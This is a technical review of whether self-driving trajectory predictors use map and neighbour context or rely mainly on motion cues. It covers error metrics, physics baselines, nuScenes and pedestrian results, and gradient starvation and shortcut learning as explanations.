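# Do self-driving trajectory predictors use the scene? Reliance on motion cues and neglect of map and neighbours

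## What a trajectory predictor takes in, puts out and is scored on

Trajectory prediction is the task of forecasting where a road user will be over the next few seconds. Self-driving cars depend on it because they must commit to a path while the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around them are still moving. Suppose a car is nearing a junction at a steady 10 metres per second. Its motion so far gives no hint that it is about to stop, but a road map may show a stop line just ahead, or there may be a queue of stationary cars at the junction. A model that uses only the car's motion will forecast that it drives on, and will forecast a stop only when the car starts to brake, as Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues point out in *Raising context awareness in motion forecasting* (2021). A model that also uses the map and the queue could forecast the stop earlier, which matters because a car at that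 speed travels 10 metres every second.

A trajectory predictor, or motion forecaster, is a model that forecasts the future movement of a road user, called the target agent. Motion cues are the target agent's own recent positions, velocity, acceleration and yaw rate (how fast its heading changes). Scene context is all other input, chiefly the map and the neighbouring road users. A blind model is a predictor that receives only motion cues.

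In most self-driving systems, prediction comes between perception and planning. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings into a list of tracked objects, and the predictor extends each track into the future. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the planner then discards paths for the self-driving car that might end in a collision with one of those futures, and picks a safe one from the rest. Errors in prediction can therefore lead to errors in planning. For example, the self-driving car may be waiting to pull out in front of the car at the junction. The planner waits longer than it has to if the predictor misses the other car's coming stop, and may pull out into that car's path if the predictor forecasts a stop that never comes.

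### The three inputs, and how Trajectron++ joins them

*Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) is an open-source predictor with a separate encoder for each of the three kinds of input. Each encoder is a small network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers.

The predictor takes in motion cues as a sequence of time steps. In the version Ben-Younes and colleagues use, each step has eight numbers for position, velocity, acceleration, heading and yaw rate. Two seconds of history at two steps per second, plus the present moment, give five steps, or 40 numbers. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, reduces these to a vector of 32 numbers.

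Trajectron++ represents neighbours in a graph, linking a neighbour to the target agent if it lies within a set distance. That distance depends on the target agent's type, because a driver looks much farther ahead than a pedestrian does. The model adds up the states of all linked neighbours of the same type before any learned processing, so the network receives ten cars in a queue as a single sum. A smaller LSTM then turns each type's sums into a summary of 8 numbers. Finally, an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each item, merges the summaries for cars, pedestrians and other types into one "influence" vector.

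The model's map input is a patch of the area around the target agent, rotated to match the agent's heading. The patch is a stack of grids, one for each kind of surface (such as driveable area, walkway or pedestrian crossing), and each cell records whether that surface is present. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, condenses the stack into another 32 numbers.

Trajectron++ then joins the three results end to end in a single vector. The weights that later layers learn in training determine how much each part affects the prediction, and those weights could in principle end up near zero for the map and the neighbours.

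At each time step, the last stage, the decoder, outputs a distribution over two controls, acceleration *a* and turning rate *ω*, rather than over positions. The model then computes positions using simple equations of vehicle motion. Over a short interval Δt, the speed changes by *a*Δt, the heading changes by *ω*Δt, and the position changes according to the speed and heading. The forecast therefore cannot contain a car that slides sideways, and it always starts from the target agent's current speed and heading. If the decoder outputs zero for both controls, the forecast is a straight line at the current speed, which is fairly good for much of ordinary driving.

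*CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) instead draws the scene as a top-down colour image of 500 by 500 pixels, with past positions as faded boxes. It runs this image through an image-recognition network and joins the output to the target agent's speed, acceleration and yaw rate. It then gives a probability to each trajectory in a ready-made set, which contains 2,206 trajectories in the largest version.

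### Several futures, each with a probability

The same past can lead to different futures. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a vehicle in a lane marked both for going straight and for turning left. Until the driver signals or starts to turn, a predictor has to allow for both. A model with a single output handles this badly, because training for low average error pushes its prediction towards the middle. Phan-Minh and colleagues note that such models can produce a path halfway between a right turn and going straight, which no driver would take. In the junction case, the same problem occurs along the road instead of across it. If the car is equally likely to stop after 13 metres or to be 30 metres on, the average is 21.5 metres, which may well be the middle of the junction.

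Modern predictors therefore output several trajectories with a probability for each, or a full probability distribution. Trajectron++ assigns a probability to each of 25 internal categories, which represent broad choices of behaviour, and then produces a distribution of paths for each category. A user can take the single most likely path or draw thousands of samples. Benchmarks often cap the number of trajectories. Waymo, the self-driving company, runs a benchmark that requires six weighted trajectories per target agent, according to *MotionLM* (2023).

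### The error measures

The usual scores compare predicted positions with recorded ones. Let *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₜ be the distances in metres between the predicted and recorded positions at each of *t* time steps. The average displacement error (ADE) is their mean, (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₜ) / *t*. The final displacement error (FDE) is the last distance, *d*ₜ. When a model outputs several trajectories, minADE is the ADE of the one closest to the recorded trajectory, and a subscript or suffix often gives the number of trajectories considered.

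Just before the driver at the junction brakes, a predictor might output two paths for the car. In path A the car continues at 10 metres per second, and in path B it slows to a stop slightly too late. All distances are in metres along the road.

| Time | True position | Path A | Error of A | Path B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 s | 12 | 20 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
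| 3 s | 13 | 30 | 17 | 16 | 3 |

Path A has an ADE of (2 + 8 + 17) / 3 = 9 metres and an FDE of 17 metres. Path B has an ADE of 2 metres and an FDE of 3 metres. The minADE over the pair is 2 metres.

Suppose the model gave path A a probability of 90% and path B only 10%. Its most likely forecast was off by 9 metres on average, but its minADE is still 2 metres, because minADE ignores the probabilities and scores only the path closest to the true one. A planner can't select the closest path, because the true one isn't known yet. Ben-Younes and colleagues therefore report both the error of the most likely trajectory and the mean error over 2,000 trajectories sampled from the whole distribution. In this example, the probability-weighted mean error is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 metres.

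The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Phan-Minh and colleagues compared two earlier predictors over six seconds, MTP with a single output path and MultiPath with 64. When only the most likely path was scored, MTP did better, with an ADE of 4.17 metres against MultiPath's 5.05. When the best of 15 paths was scored, MultiPath's ADE fell to 1.86 metres, while MTP's stayed at 4.17 because it had only one path.

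Negative log-likelihood does take the probabilities into account. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. If paths A and B were the only possible outcomes and B came true, the model above would score −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If it had given B a probability of 0.9 instead, it would score about 0.1. Real positions vary continuously, so Salzmann and colleagues draw 2,000 trajectories, fit a smooth density to them and use the density at the true position in place of a probability. A density can exceed 1, which is why many published values are negative.

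The off-road rate is the share of predicted trajectories that leave the driveable area. Unlike the other measures, it is computed from the forecast and the map, without a recorded future. It is a fairly direct sign of trouble with road edges, but it doesn't capture other failures to use the scene. Paths A and B both stay on the road, so a model that ignores every stop line and queue could still have an off-road rate of zero.

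### Datasets, protocols and two ways of testing

Most of the evidence comes from three families of recorded driving data. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. In its prediction benchmark, models get 2 seconds of history and predict the next 6. The first version of Argoverse has 2 seconds of history and a 3-second horizon, while *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) has 5 seconds of history and a 6-second horizon. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, introduced in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), has the shortest history, at 1 second, and the longest horizon, at 8 seconds.

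The datasets also differ in the kind of driving they contain. Ettinger and colleagues observe that vehicles commonly drive straight at constant velocity, and they biased their choice of target agents in the Waymo data against such cases. Wilson and colleagues searched their recordings for crowded scenes and unusual movements. They report that nuScenes was not mined in this way. The first Argoverse was also mined, but *Efficient Motion Prediction* (2024) describes its sequences as rather simple, with most vehicles going straight ahead. A predictor that predicts well from motion cues in nuScenes may not do so in the Waymo data.

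For the same reason, error figures from different protocols cannot be compared, even when they come from the same dataset. For example, Salzmann and colleagues and Ben-Younes and colleagues both used nuScenes to test a simple rule that a vehicle keeps its present speed and heading. After 4 seconds, the rule was off by 2.73 metres in the first study and by 5.53 metres in the second, because the studies tested it on different vehicles. Ben-Younes and colleagues used the official benchmark split, from which Phan-Minh and colleagues had removed stationary vehicles, whereas Salzmann and colleagues counted every tracked vehicle with at least 4 seconds of recorded future. Parked cars, for which the rule is almost perfect, probably explain much of the gap.

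Other differences are easy to miss. Salzmann and colleagues trained Trajectron++ to forecast 3 seconds ahead, while Ben-Younes and colleagues retrained it for 6. *Motion Forecasting in Continuous Driving* (2024) cuts the history on the first Argoverse from 2 seconds to 1. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* measures errors at 3, 5 and 8 seconds, and ranks entries by a precision score instead of by distance. Scores are safe to compare only when the same researchers ran both models, or both versions of one model, on the same target agents.

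All of these benchmarks are open-loop, meaning that they compare the model's output with a recorded drive, which the output cannot affect. In closed-loop testing, the predictor runs inside the full driving system, in a simulator or on the road, so its forecasts affect what the self-driving car does and therefore the predictor's next inputs. Closed-loop tests can expose failures that do not show up in distance errors, such as forecasts so cautious that the car stops when the way is clear. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) add in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that open-loop benchmarks usually assume perfect perception, and warn that a better prediction score does not necessarily improve the full system.

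### Shortcuts, and three claims about context

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as the real world. In trajectory prediction, the suspected shortcut is to assume that a vehicle will keep doing what it is doing now. Ben-Younes and colleagues describe a model that forecasts a stop because the car has started to brake, when the underlying reason for the stop is heavy traffic at the junction ahead. The forecast is correct and scores well, but the same rule would have given the wrong answer a second earlier, when the car was still at full speed.

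The rule is reasonable in itself, because cars have momentum and any sound predictor should use that. Reliance on motion cues becomes a shortcut when a predictor uses them instead of the scene in cases where the scene indicates that the motion will change.

Discussions of the problem tend to conflate three claims: that predictors don't need context, that they don't use it, and that they use it wrongly.

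Context is not needed for a given dataset and score if even an excellent predictor would gain little from the map and the neighbours, because motion cues already determine most of the answer. This is surely true for one second of driving on an empty, straight road, but it is false for the car nearing the junction.

A particular trained model does not use context if its forecasts stay the same whatever the map and the neighbours look like. Such a model would forecast the same path through a junction whether or not a queue was in the way. A model can neglect context that it needs, and it can also use context it could do without, for instance by predicting a bend from the lane lines when the car's yaw rate already indicates the turn.

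Ben-Younes and colleagues found that Trajectron++ forecasts almost as well without the map and the neighbours. This could mean that the scene has little to add, or that it has plenty to add and the model failed to learn from it. People perhaps confuse these two claims because the same result fits both. Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as a different model that forecasts clearly better with the same context on the same data.

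A model that uses context wrongly responds to the scene in ways that make its forecasts worse. Its prediction for the car at the junction might change when a parked van on the far side of the road is deleted from its input, or swing onto the pavement when a lane line is shifted slightly. Average error alone can fail to distinguish this fault from neglect. The remedies differ, because training that puts more weight on the scene should help a model that ignores it but could further harm one that already overreacts. One predictor can have both faults if it ignores the map and responds too strongly to neighbours.

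## How well motion alone predicts where a vehicle will go

The map and the neighbours can improve a forecast only where motion cues leave something unexplained. A simple way to see how much is to forecast with basic physics, without any learning, and look at the errors. Phan-Minh and colleagues used four physics rules as baselines for CoverNet, and Ben-Younes and colleagues later compared Trajectron++ with the same four.

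### Four ways to extrapolate

Each rule starts from the target vehicle's current speed *v*, acceleration *a* and yaw rate *ω*, and assumes that *a* and *ω* stay constant over the prediction horizon. If the vehicle starts at the origin facing along the *x* axis, then after *t* seconds its speed is *v* + *at* and its heading is *ωt*, and integrating its velocity over time gives its position. The simpler rules set *a*, *ω* or both to zero.

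| Rule | Distance ahead (*x*) | Distance to the left (*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity and yaw | *vt* | 0 |
| Constant velocity and yaw rate | (*v*/*ω*) sin *ωt* | (*v*/*ω*)(1 − cos *ωt*) |
| Constant acceleration and yaw | *vt* + ½*at*² | 0 |
| Constant acceleration and yaw rate | [(*v* + *at*)*ω* sin *ωt* + *a* cos *ωt* − *a*] / *ω*² | [*vω* − (*v* + *at*)*ω* cos *ωt* + *a* sin *ωt*] / *ω*² |

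In the second row, "constant velocity" means constant speed, since the direction changes. In this report and in most papers, "constant velocity" on its own means the rule in the first row. The last row is the general case from *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026), simplified for a car that starts at the origin.

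The formulas for these four baselines have no term for a lane, a stop line or another car, which makes them useful as a test of motion cues alone. Wang and colleagues describe other physics models that do include such terms, for example by moving the car along a lane instead of in a straight line, or by slowing it behind the vehicle in front.

### Where the rules work and where they fail

If a car travelling at 10 metres per second on an open road speeds up slightly, by 0.1 m/s², a constant-velocity model predicts that it will be 60 metres ahead after six seconds, while its actual position is 61.8 metres ahead. The average error over twelve half-second steps is about 0.7 metres. Plenty of driving is this steady. *How would surround vehicles move?* (2018) notes that constant velocity captures most vehicle motion on freeways, and that a constant yaw rate can help with lane changes.

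Suppose the driver brakes at 2 m/s² instead. The car stops after 5 seconds and 25 metres, but constant velocity still puts it at 60 metres after six seconds, an error of 35 metres. The error is 1 metre after one second and 9 metres after three. If the braking has already begun, the constant-acceleration rule puts the car at 24 metres after six seconds, 1 metre short, because the formula makes the car reverse for the last second. If the driver is only about to brake, as in the earlier junction example, *a* is still zero and all four rules give 60 metres.

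On a bend, the straight-line forecast is off to the side. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a yaw rate of 0.1 radians per second turns through 34 degrees in six seconds. It ends up 56.5 metres ahead and 17.5 metres to the left, about 18 metres from the straight-line forecast. The constant-yaw-rate rule is exact here for as long as the bend lasts.

But the constant-yaw-rate rule keeps a car turning in the forecast after the real turn has ended. Suppose a car turns left at a junction at 5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second. It completes a quarter turn in just over three seconds and drives off down the side road. After six seconds, the forecast has the car facing almost back the way it came, nearly 10 metres from its true position. A map that shows the side road would help to correct this.

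Small measurement errors also grow with time. If a system calculates speed from two positions half a second apart, an error of 20 centimetres in the later one changes the speed by 0.4 metres per second and the six-second forecast by 2.4 metres. The same error changes the estimated acceleration by 0.8 m/s², which moves the constant-acceleration forecast by a further 14.4 metres. Justo Miro and colleagues found vehicle positions that were wrong by up to 2.5 metres in the driving datasets they checked, including Argoverse 2, with fast-moving objects the worst affected. A lidar sweep takes about a tenth of a second, and a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. Position errors affect the speed estimate only if they vary from frame to frame.

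This is probably one reason why forecasts based on acceleration are so unsteady. Ben-Younes and colleagues measured the spread of successive forecasts of the same future position. It was 3.33 metres for constant velocity, the simplest rule, and 6.55 metres for constant acceleration with constant yaw. The learned model Trajectron++ was slightly less steady than constant velocity, with a spread of 3.55 metres.

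### The scores on nuScenes

Since each rule suits a different kind of driving, Phan-Minh and colleagues also defined a physics oracle. For each vehicle, it runs all four rules, compares their predictions with the recorded future and keeps the one with the lowest average error. It is a research benchmark and could never run in a car, because it needs the recorded future to choose a prediction.

Ben-Younes and colleagues report the following errors on nuScenes, in metres. The Trajectron++ scores are for its single most likely path.

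| Forecast | ADE at 1 s | ADE at 3 s | ADE at 6 s | FDE at 6 s | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity and yaw | 0.46 | 1.61 | 4.61 | 11.21 | 14% |
| Physics oracle | 0.43 | 1.33 | 3.70 | 9.09 | 12% |
| Trajectron++ | 0.13 | 0.86 | 3.65 | 10.45 | 23% |

At six seconds, Trajectron++, which takes the map and the neighbours as input, has an ADE of 3.65 metres. The oracle, which uses neither, has an ADE of 3.70 metres and comes closer to the final position. Ben-Younes and colleagues treat the oracle's score as "a coarse upper bound" on what a blind model could achieve, and conclude that learned models hardly beat the oracle over long horizons.

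The near-tie is less damning than it looks, because the oracle chooses its rule after seeing where the car went. Suppose many cars have just begun to brake. Half of the drivers go on to stop, and the other half release the pedal at once and carry on. The oracle picks constant acceleration for the first half and constant velocity for the second, and predicts both almost perfectly. A predictor that has to commit to one path can't do this, however well it uses motion cues. Any method that had to choose among the four rules in advance would score 3.70 metres at best, and probably a good deal worse.

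It is fairer to compare a single predicted path from each method. Constant velocity has an ADE of 4.61 metres at six seconds, so Trajectron++ improves on it by 21%. The gain is real, but it need not come from the scene. At one second the improvement is 72%, and a stop line or a queue seldom matters much over so short a time. The model's two seconds of history should help it smooth out noise and detect trends that a single speed reading misses. Its advantage in final-position error grows to 1.38 metres at four seconds, then shrinks to 0.76 metres at six. If the map were helping much, this advantage should keep growing, because the map matters more at longer horizons.

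In a scene described by Phan-Minh and colleagues, for example, a car approaches a bend, and CoverNet, which takes a picture of the map as input, first forecasts straight paths. It switches to left turns when the car starts to slow down. Slowing is a motion cue, but the model must have got the direction of the turn from something else, perhaps the map.

A learned model can beat the oracle and still ignore the scene. All four of the oracle's rules hold the controls fixed for six seconds, which few drivers do. A trained network can learn from motion cues alone how drivers usually ease off the brake or straighten up after a turn. HalentNet, a variant of Trajectron++, reached an error of 3.17 metres with the map and the neighbours removed.

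### More guesses, and a second dataset

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to give the learned model several guesses too. When Phan-Minh and colleagues scored the best of five paths, one version of CoverNet had an error of 1.96 metres, compared with 3.70 for the best of the oracle's four. The learned paths therefore cover the likely futures much better than the four rules do. This doesn't show that the model used the scene, though, because any sensible spread of guesses lowers a best-of-several score.

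The oracle also does worse on other data. Boulton, Grigore and Wolff (2020), in *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge*, ran it on the first version of Argoverse with a three-second horizon. Its ADE was 2.26 metres, barely better than the 2.33 metres for constant velocity. Every learned model they tested had an ADE between 1.75 and 1.94 metres on its most likely path, so all of them beat the oracle despite its hindsight, whereas all of them did worse than the oracle on nuScenes in the same study.

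One possible explanation is measurement quality. People labelled the positions in nuScenes by hand, whereas a tracking system estimated those in Argoverse, with some error. Noisy positions give poor estimates of acceleration and yaw rate, so the three rules that use these estimates add little. A learned model can reduce the noise by averaging over its two seconds of history. The map may also have helped, but the comparison can't separate the two effects.

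Phan-Minh and colleagues' own recordings from Singapore, which have high-quality tracks at ten positions per second, fit this explanation. Over six seconds, the oracle cut the error from 3.63 metres to 1.88, as good as the best single path from any learned model they tried. On nuScenes, which has two positions per second, it cut the error only from 4.61 metres to 3.70. The kind of driving may also differ between the two datasets, so this comparison is only suggestive.

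Even the nuScenes figures differ between studies, for what should be the same rules on the same vehicles. Boulton and colleagues give 4.11 metres for constant velocity and 2.97 for the oracle, while the other two studies give 4.61 and 3.70. These differences of 0.50 and 0.73 metres are much larger than the 0.05-metre gap between the oracle and Trajectron++.

### Straight roads and low off-road rates

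Simple extrapolation owes much of its success to how often vehicles drive straight. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. They argue that in most such cases it is enough to keep the current speed, direction or turning rate. Their figure is for the car that recorded the data. The target agents around it drive on the same streets, but their share could be different, particularly because the prediction benchmark leaves out parked vehicles.

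A vehicle that drives straight can also change speed. The braking car in the example above never leaves its lane, but the constant-velocity forecast misses it by 35 metres. Phan-Minh and colleagues counted how often a forecast stayed within 2 metres of the true position at every step for six seconds. Constant-velocity forecasts did so for 9% of the nuScenes vehicles, and the oracle's forecasts did so for 12%. If most of these vehicles were going straight, most of the large errors must have come from changes of speed.

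Motion cues largely determine where a vehicle will be over the next second or two, but they leave much uncertain at six seconds. According to Caesar and colleagues, moving cars in nuScenes average 6.6 metres per second, or about 40 metres in six seconds. The constant-velocity prediction has an error of only 0.64 metres after one second, but its final error is 11.21 metres, more than a quarter of the distance travelled. The map and the neighbours could provide some of the missing information, though part of it depends on choices that drivers haven't made yet.

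Straight roads also make the off-road rate a weak test of map use. In a comparison by Ben-Younes and colleagues, only 14% of constant-velocity forecasts leave the driveable area, even though the method has no map, and the oracle's rate is 12%. CoverNet's rate is barely lower, at 11%, so it isn't evidence that CoverNet uses the map. A high rate is more informative. Trajectron++ receives the driveable area as an input, but 23% of its most likely forecasts leave that area, a higher rate than constant velocity's, which suggests that it doesn't make good use of road edges.

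### Constant velocity and pedestrians

The best-known result of this kind concerns pedestrians. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller et al., 2019) compared a constant-velocity model with neural networks on five scenes from two standard datasets, filmed in places like university campuses and shopping streets. The models received 3.2 seconds of walking and predicted the next 4.8. The researchers tested the networks on each scene after training them on the other four.

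Constant velocity, which used only the last two positions, had an average ADE of 0.39 metres. The two leading neural networks that output a single path had 0.44 and 0.45, constant acceleration had 0.84, and a plain LSTM had 0.99. The ranking varied by scene. The LSTM was slightly more accurate in one, with 0.54 metres against 0.58 for constant velocity, but in another, outside a hotel, its error was 2.91 metres and constant velocity's was 0.27.

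Part of the result comes from the hotel scene, where most people walked up or down the picture, whereas in the other four scenes most walked across it. The networks had learned the usual direction of walking and applied it where it didn't hold. When Schöller and colleagues fed the networks relative movements and rotated the training paths at random, the average error of one network fell from 0.79 to 0.41 metres, which roughly matched constant velocity but did not beat it.

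Schöller and colleagues then tested whether the other inputs helped. Networks given only the latest movement did as well as networks given the full history. Adding the past positions of the 12 nearest people made the forecasts worse, raising the better network's ADE from 0.41 to 0.45 metres. Even adding the neighbours' true future positions didn't help, and one network given them still forecast a path straight into a group of people standing still. Schöller and colleagues leave open whether people in these scenes rarely affect each other's paths or whether the networks failed to learn how they do.

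The study also shows that a best-of-several score can improve without any new information. The researchers made 20 constant-velocity predictions by adding random noise to the walking direction, and the error dropped from 0.39 to 0.28 metres. That was the lowest average in the comparison, ahead of 0.32 for Social GAN, a neural network that was also allowed 20 predictions. Social GAN had lower error in three of the five scenes, but its average was worse because it did badly in the other two.

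These results are from 2019 and come from small datasets and the networks of the time. Schöller and colleagues suggested that interactions involving vehicles might be much easier to predict, because vehicles move in more structured surroundings. Later work showed that location can matter for pedestrians too. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) presents a model that learns where walking routes branch. Its predictions included the pedestrian's end point 95% of the time, against 39% for constant velocity. The comparison favours the model somewhat because it could predict several end points, but a straight line is clearly a poor guide to where someone will finally end up.

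Wang and colleagues report that deep learning has since come to dominate the large benchmarks, but that simple motion models remain acceptable for short horizons where the surroundings have little influence. People still use them within those limits. For example, *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a planner for robots that move among people. The planner forecasts pedestrians on straight paths with constant velocity.

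## Why training can settle on motion and neglect the scene

Motion cues predict so well partly because they already contain the driver's response to the scene. When a driver brakes for a red light, for example, the deceleration soon shows up in the car's recorded motion. From then on, a predictor can forecast the stop without using the light. Before that, it can forecast the stop only from the scene, as in the earlier junction example.

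### What the scene adds to the motion

Mutual information can quantify this. I(future; context) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the future. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The conditional version, I(future; context | motion), is the further reduction from knowing the context when the motion is already known. It can be small even when I(future; context) is large.

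Suppose 100 cars are each approaching a traffic light. Fifty have a green light and will drive on. The other 50 have a red light and will stop, and all but five of them are already braking.

| Motion now | Red light, will stop | Green light, will drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 45 | 0 |
| Steady speed | 5 | 50 |

The colour of the light determines whether a car stops, so on its own it provides 1 bit of information. A blind model can predict from motion that the 45 braking cars will stop. Judged by motion alone, each of the 55 steady cars has a 1-in-11 chance of stopping, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty per steady car, or 0.24 bits averaged over all 100 cars. The light therefore adds only 0.24 bits to the information that motion provides. A blind model that always picks the likelier outcome is right for 95 of the 100 cars.

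This figure also limits how much training can gain from context. Trajectron++ and many other predictors learn by lowering their negative log-likelihood, and on that measure an ideal model with context beats an ideal blind model by exactly the conditional information. Ben-Younes and colleagues write that a predictor should learn p(*y* | *X*, *C*), the probability of a future *y* given the motion *X* and the context *C*, but in the worst cases it learns only p(*y* | *X*). When the conditional information is small, the two distributions are close on average, though they differ completely for the five drivers about to brake.

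The light is still useful after a car brakes, because it may turn green again, and the stop line helps to show where the car will halt. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a test of causal reasoning for driving models, makes a related distinction between "sustaining" causes, which constrain the car now, and "triggering" causes, which constrained it earlier in the past two seconds but no longer do. A light that stays red is a sustaining cause, while a pedestrian who made the car slow down and has since left the road is a triggering one. The car's speed now reflects most of what matters about that pedestrian.

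### What an average hides

Suppose a model that doesn't use the scene errs by 1 metre in 95% of cases and by 12 metres in the other 5%, where the driver's next move can be predicted only from the scene. Its mean error is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.55 metres. A model that used the scene perfectly would cut the error in those cases to 1 metre, bringing the mean down to 1.0 metre. Removing every large error would therefore reduce the mean error by only 0.55 metres.

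A realistic gain would be smaller, since a model that halves the error in the hard cases would still have a mean error of 1.25 metres. If hard cases make up 1% of the data instead of 5%, even perfect use of the scene reduces the mean error by only 0.11 metres. That is much less than the 0.50-metre difference between published figures for the constant-velocity model on nuScenes.

A model can also get the same improvement without using the scene. Cutting the error in the easy cases from 1 metre to 0.42 metres lowers the mean by 0.55 metres, and better smoothing of noisy tracks might achieve part of that. But a model whose use of the map adds 0.58 metres to its error in every easy case loses everything it gained in the hard ones.

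Training can push a model strongly to fix the hard cases even when they are rare. How strongly depends on the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower. If the loss is mean distance, the hard cases contribute 0.6 of the 1.55 metres, or 39%. If it is mean squared distance, they contribute 88%, because squaring turns a 12-metre error into 144.

But a predictor that outputs several paths or a probability distribution can reduce its loss on the hard cases by hedging. In the traffic-light example, it can give every steady car a small probability of stopping, whatever the colour of the light. This brings a blind model's loss to within 0.24 bits of a perfect model's. Its minADE could be nearly perfect, since one of its two paths is right whether or not the car stops.

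### Networks learn the easiest input first

The order in which a network learns can also limit how well it learns to use the scene. A network trains by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and by more when the gradient is larger. Motion cues are easier to use than the scene. Trajectron++ starts every forecast from the current speed and heading, so it makes a fair forecast before it has learned anything. To use a queue or a stop line, it must first learn to find the relevant parts of the map and the relevant neighbours, when most of what it sees may have no bearing on the target agent. In CausalDriveBench, which uses nuScenes scenes, 46.8% of the questions concern objects with no plausible influence on the self-driving car, and 33.2% concern objects that affect it now. Chembu and colleagues attribute this to the natural mix of visible objects.

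Once a network handles most examples correctly using a common feature, those examples produce little gradient, so the network can be slower to learn rarer features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect.

The traffic-light example shows how much learning the motion first weakens the training signal for the light. In a model that chooses between two outcomes and trains on log-loss, each example pushes on the weights with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct outcome. At the start, *p* is 0.5 for every car. Red always means a stop and green never does, so all 100 cars push the model to use the light, with a combined strength of 50. If the model learns the motion first, it gives the 45 braking cars a 99% chance of stopping, and each of them pushes with a strength of only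 0.01. The 50 steady cars with a green light push with 0.09 each, and the five with a red light push with 0.91 each. The total falls to about 9.5, so the model would still learn the light eventually, but more slowly.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, in a simplified network with two linked features, the stronger one feature is, the less the trained network responds to the other. The paper also tests larger networks on telling low handwritten digits from high ones in coloured images. The colour matched the label 80 to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. Standard training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network given the digits in grey reached 73.0% on the test, so their shapes were informative. Penalising large outputs raised the test accuracy of the network with colour to 68.4%, although the researchers tuned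 all the methods with access to the test conditions.

Another experiment in *Gradient Starvation* resembles the averaging example. A network had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Standard training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% in the worst group. With a version of the penalty, overall accuracy fell to 91.6%, but accuracy in the worst group rose to 83.2%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have kept the standard network, which relied on the shortcut.

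A network may stop learning about the scene even if it gets the hard training cases right. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input always gave the right answer. Another was ten times as large but agreed with the answer only 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 were noise. The model got every training example right, yet scored below 40% on test data in which the larger input was usually wrong. It had used that input for the examples where it was right and fitted the rest through chance patterns in the noise. A trajectory predictor might similarly memorise the few late brakers in its training data from incidental details, such as the outline of a particular junction, and then have no error left to make it learn about stop lines.

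Ben-Younes and colleagues offer a different diagnosis. They think predictors converge to a local minimum, a solution that no small change to the weights can improve. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the model found a solution that was almost perfect on the training data but failed elsewhere. Its training loss fell to about a billionth, so it wasn't stuck at a high loss.

These results apply only partly to trajectory prediction because they concern classification. CoverNet is a classifier that chooses from a fixed set of trajectories, but many predictors output positions or continuous distributions. *Gradient Starvation* notes that learning differs under squared error. When a driver is about to brake, a model that ignores the scene can be wrong by many metres, which keeps the gradient large under that loss. For predictors trained with squared error, the easy input probably delays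 learning from the scene more than it prevents it.

Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature remains reliable in new data, a network that ignores weaker features is less likely to fit noise. In steady driving, a predictor that neglects the map might do slightly better than one that has learned accidental details of it.

### Greedy learning from several inputs

Researchers have found much the same pattern in networks that combine different kinds of data. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose that such a network comes to rely on the input it learns from fastest and doesn't go on to learn from the others. They measure this with the conditional utilisation rate, the share of its accuracy that a network branch loses when the researchers cut off the other input.

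In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth images, the rate was 0.63 for depth given colour and 0.01 for colour given depth. If both branches were 80% accurate, losing depth would reduce the colour branch's accuracy to about 30%, while losing colour would lower the depth branch's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The rate of 0.01 isn't proof of greedy learning, because colour might add no useful information to depth. Wu and colleagues found stronger evidence when they adjusted training to balance how fast networks learned from each input, and the networks performed better on new examples from three datasets.

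*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that anomaly-detection networks using colour and depth images suppress one of the two inputs, even though a network trained on that input alone performs well. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that early training had a lasting effect on how well networks combined stereo or multi-view images, although neither input was more informative than the other. If trajectory predictors behave the same way, one that learns motion first may never make full use of the map, however long it trains.

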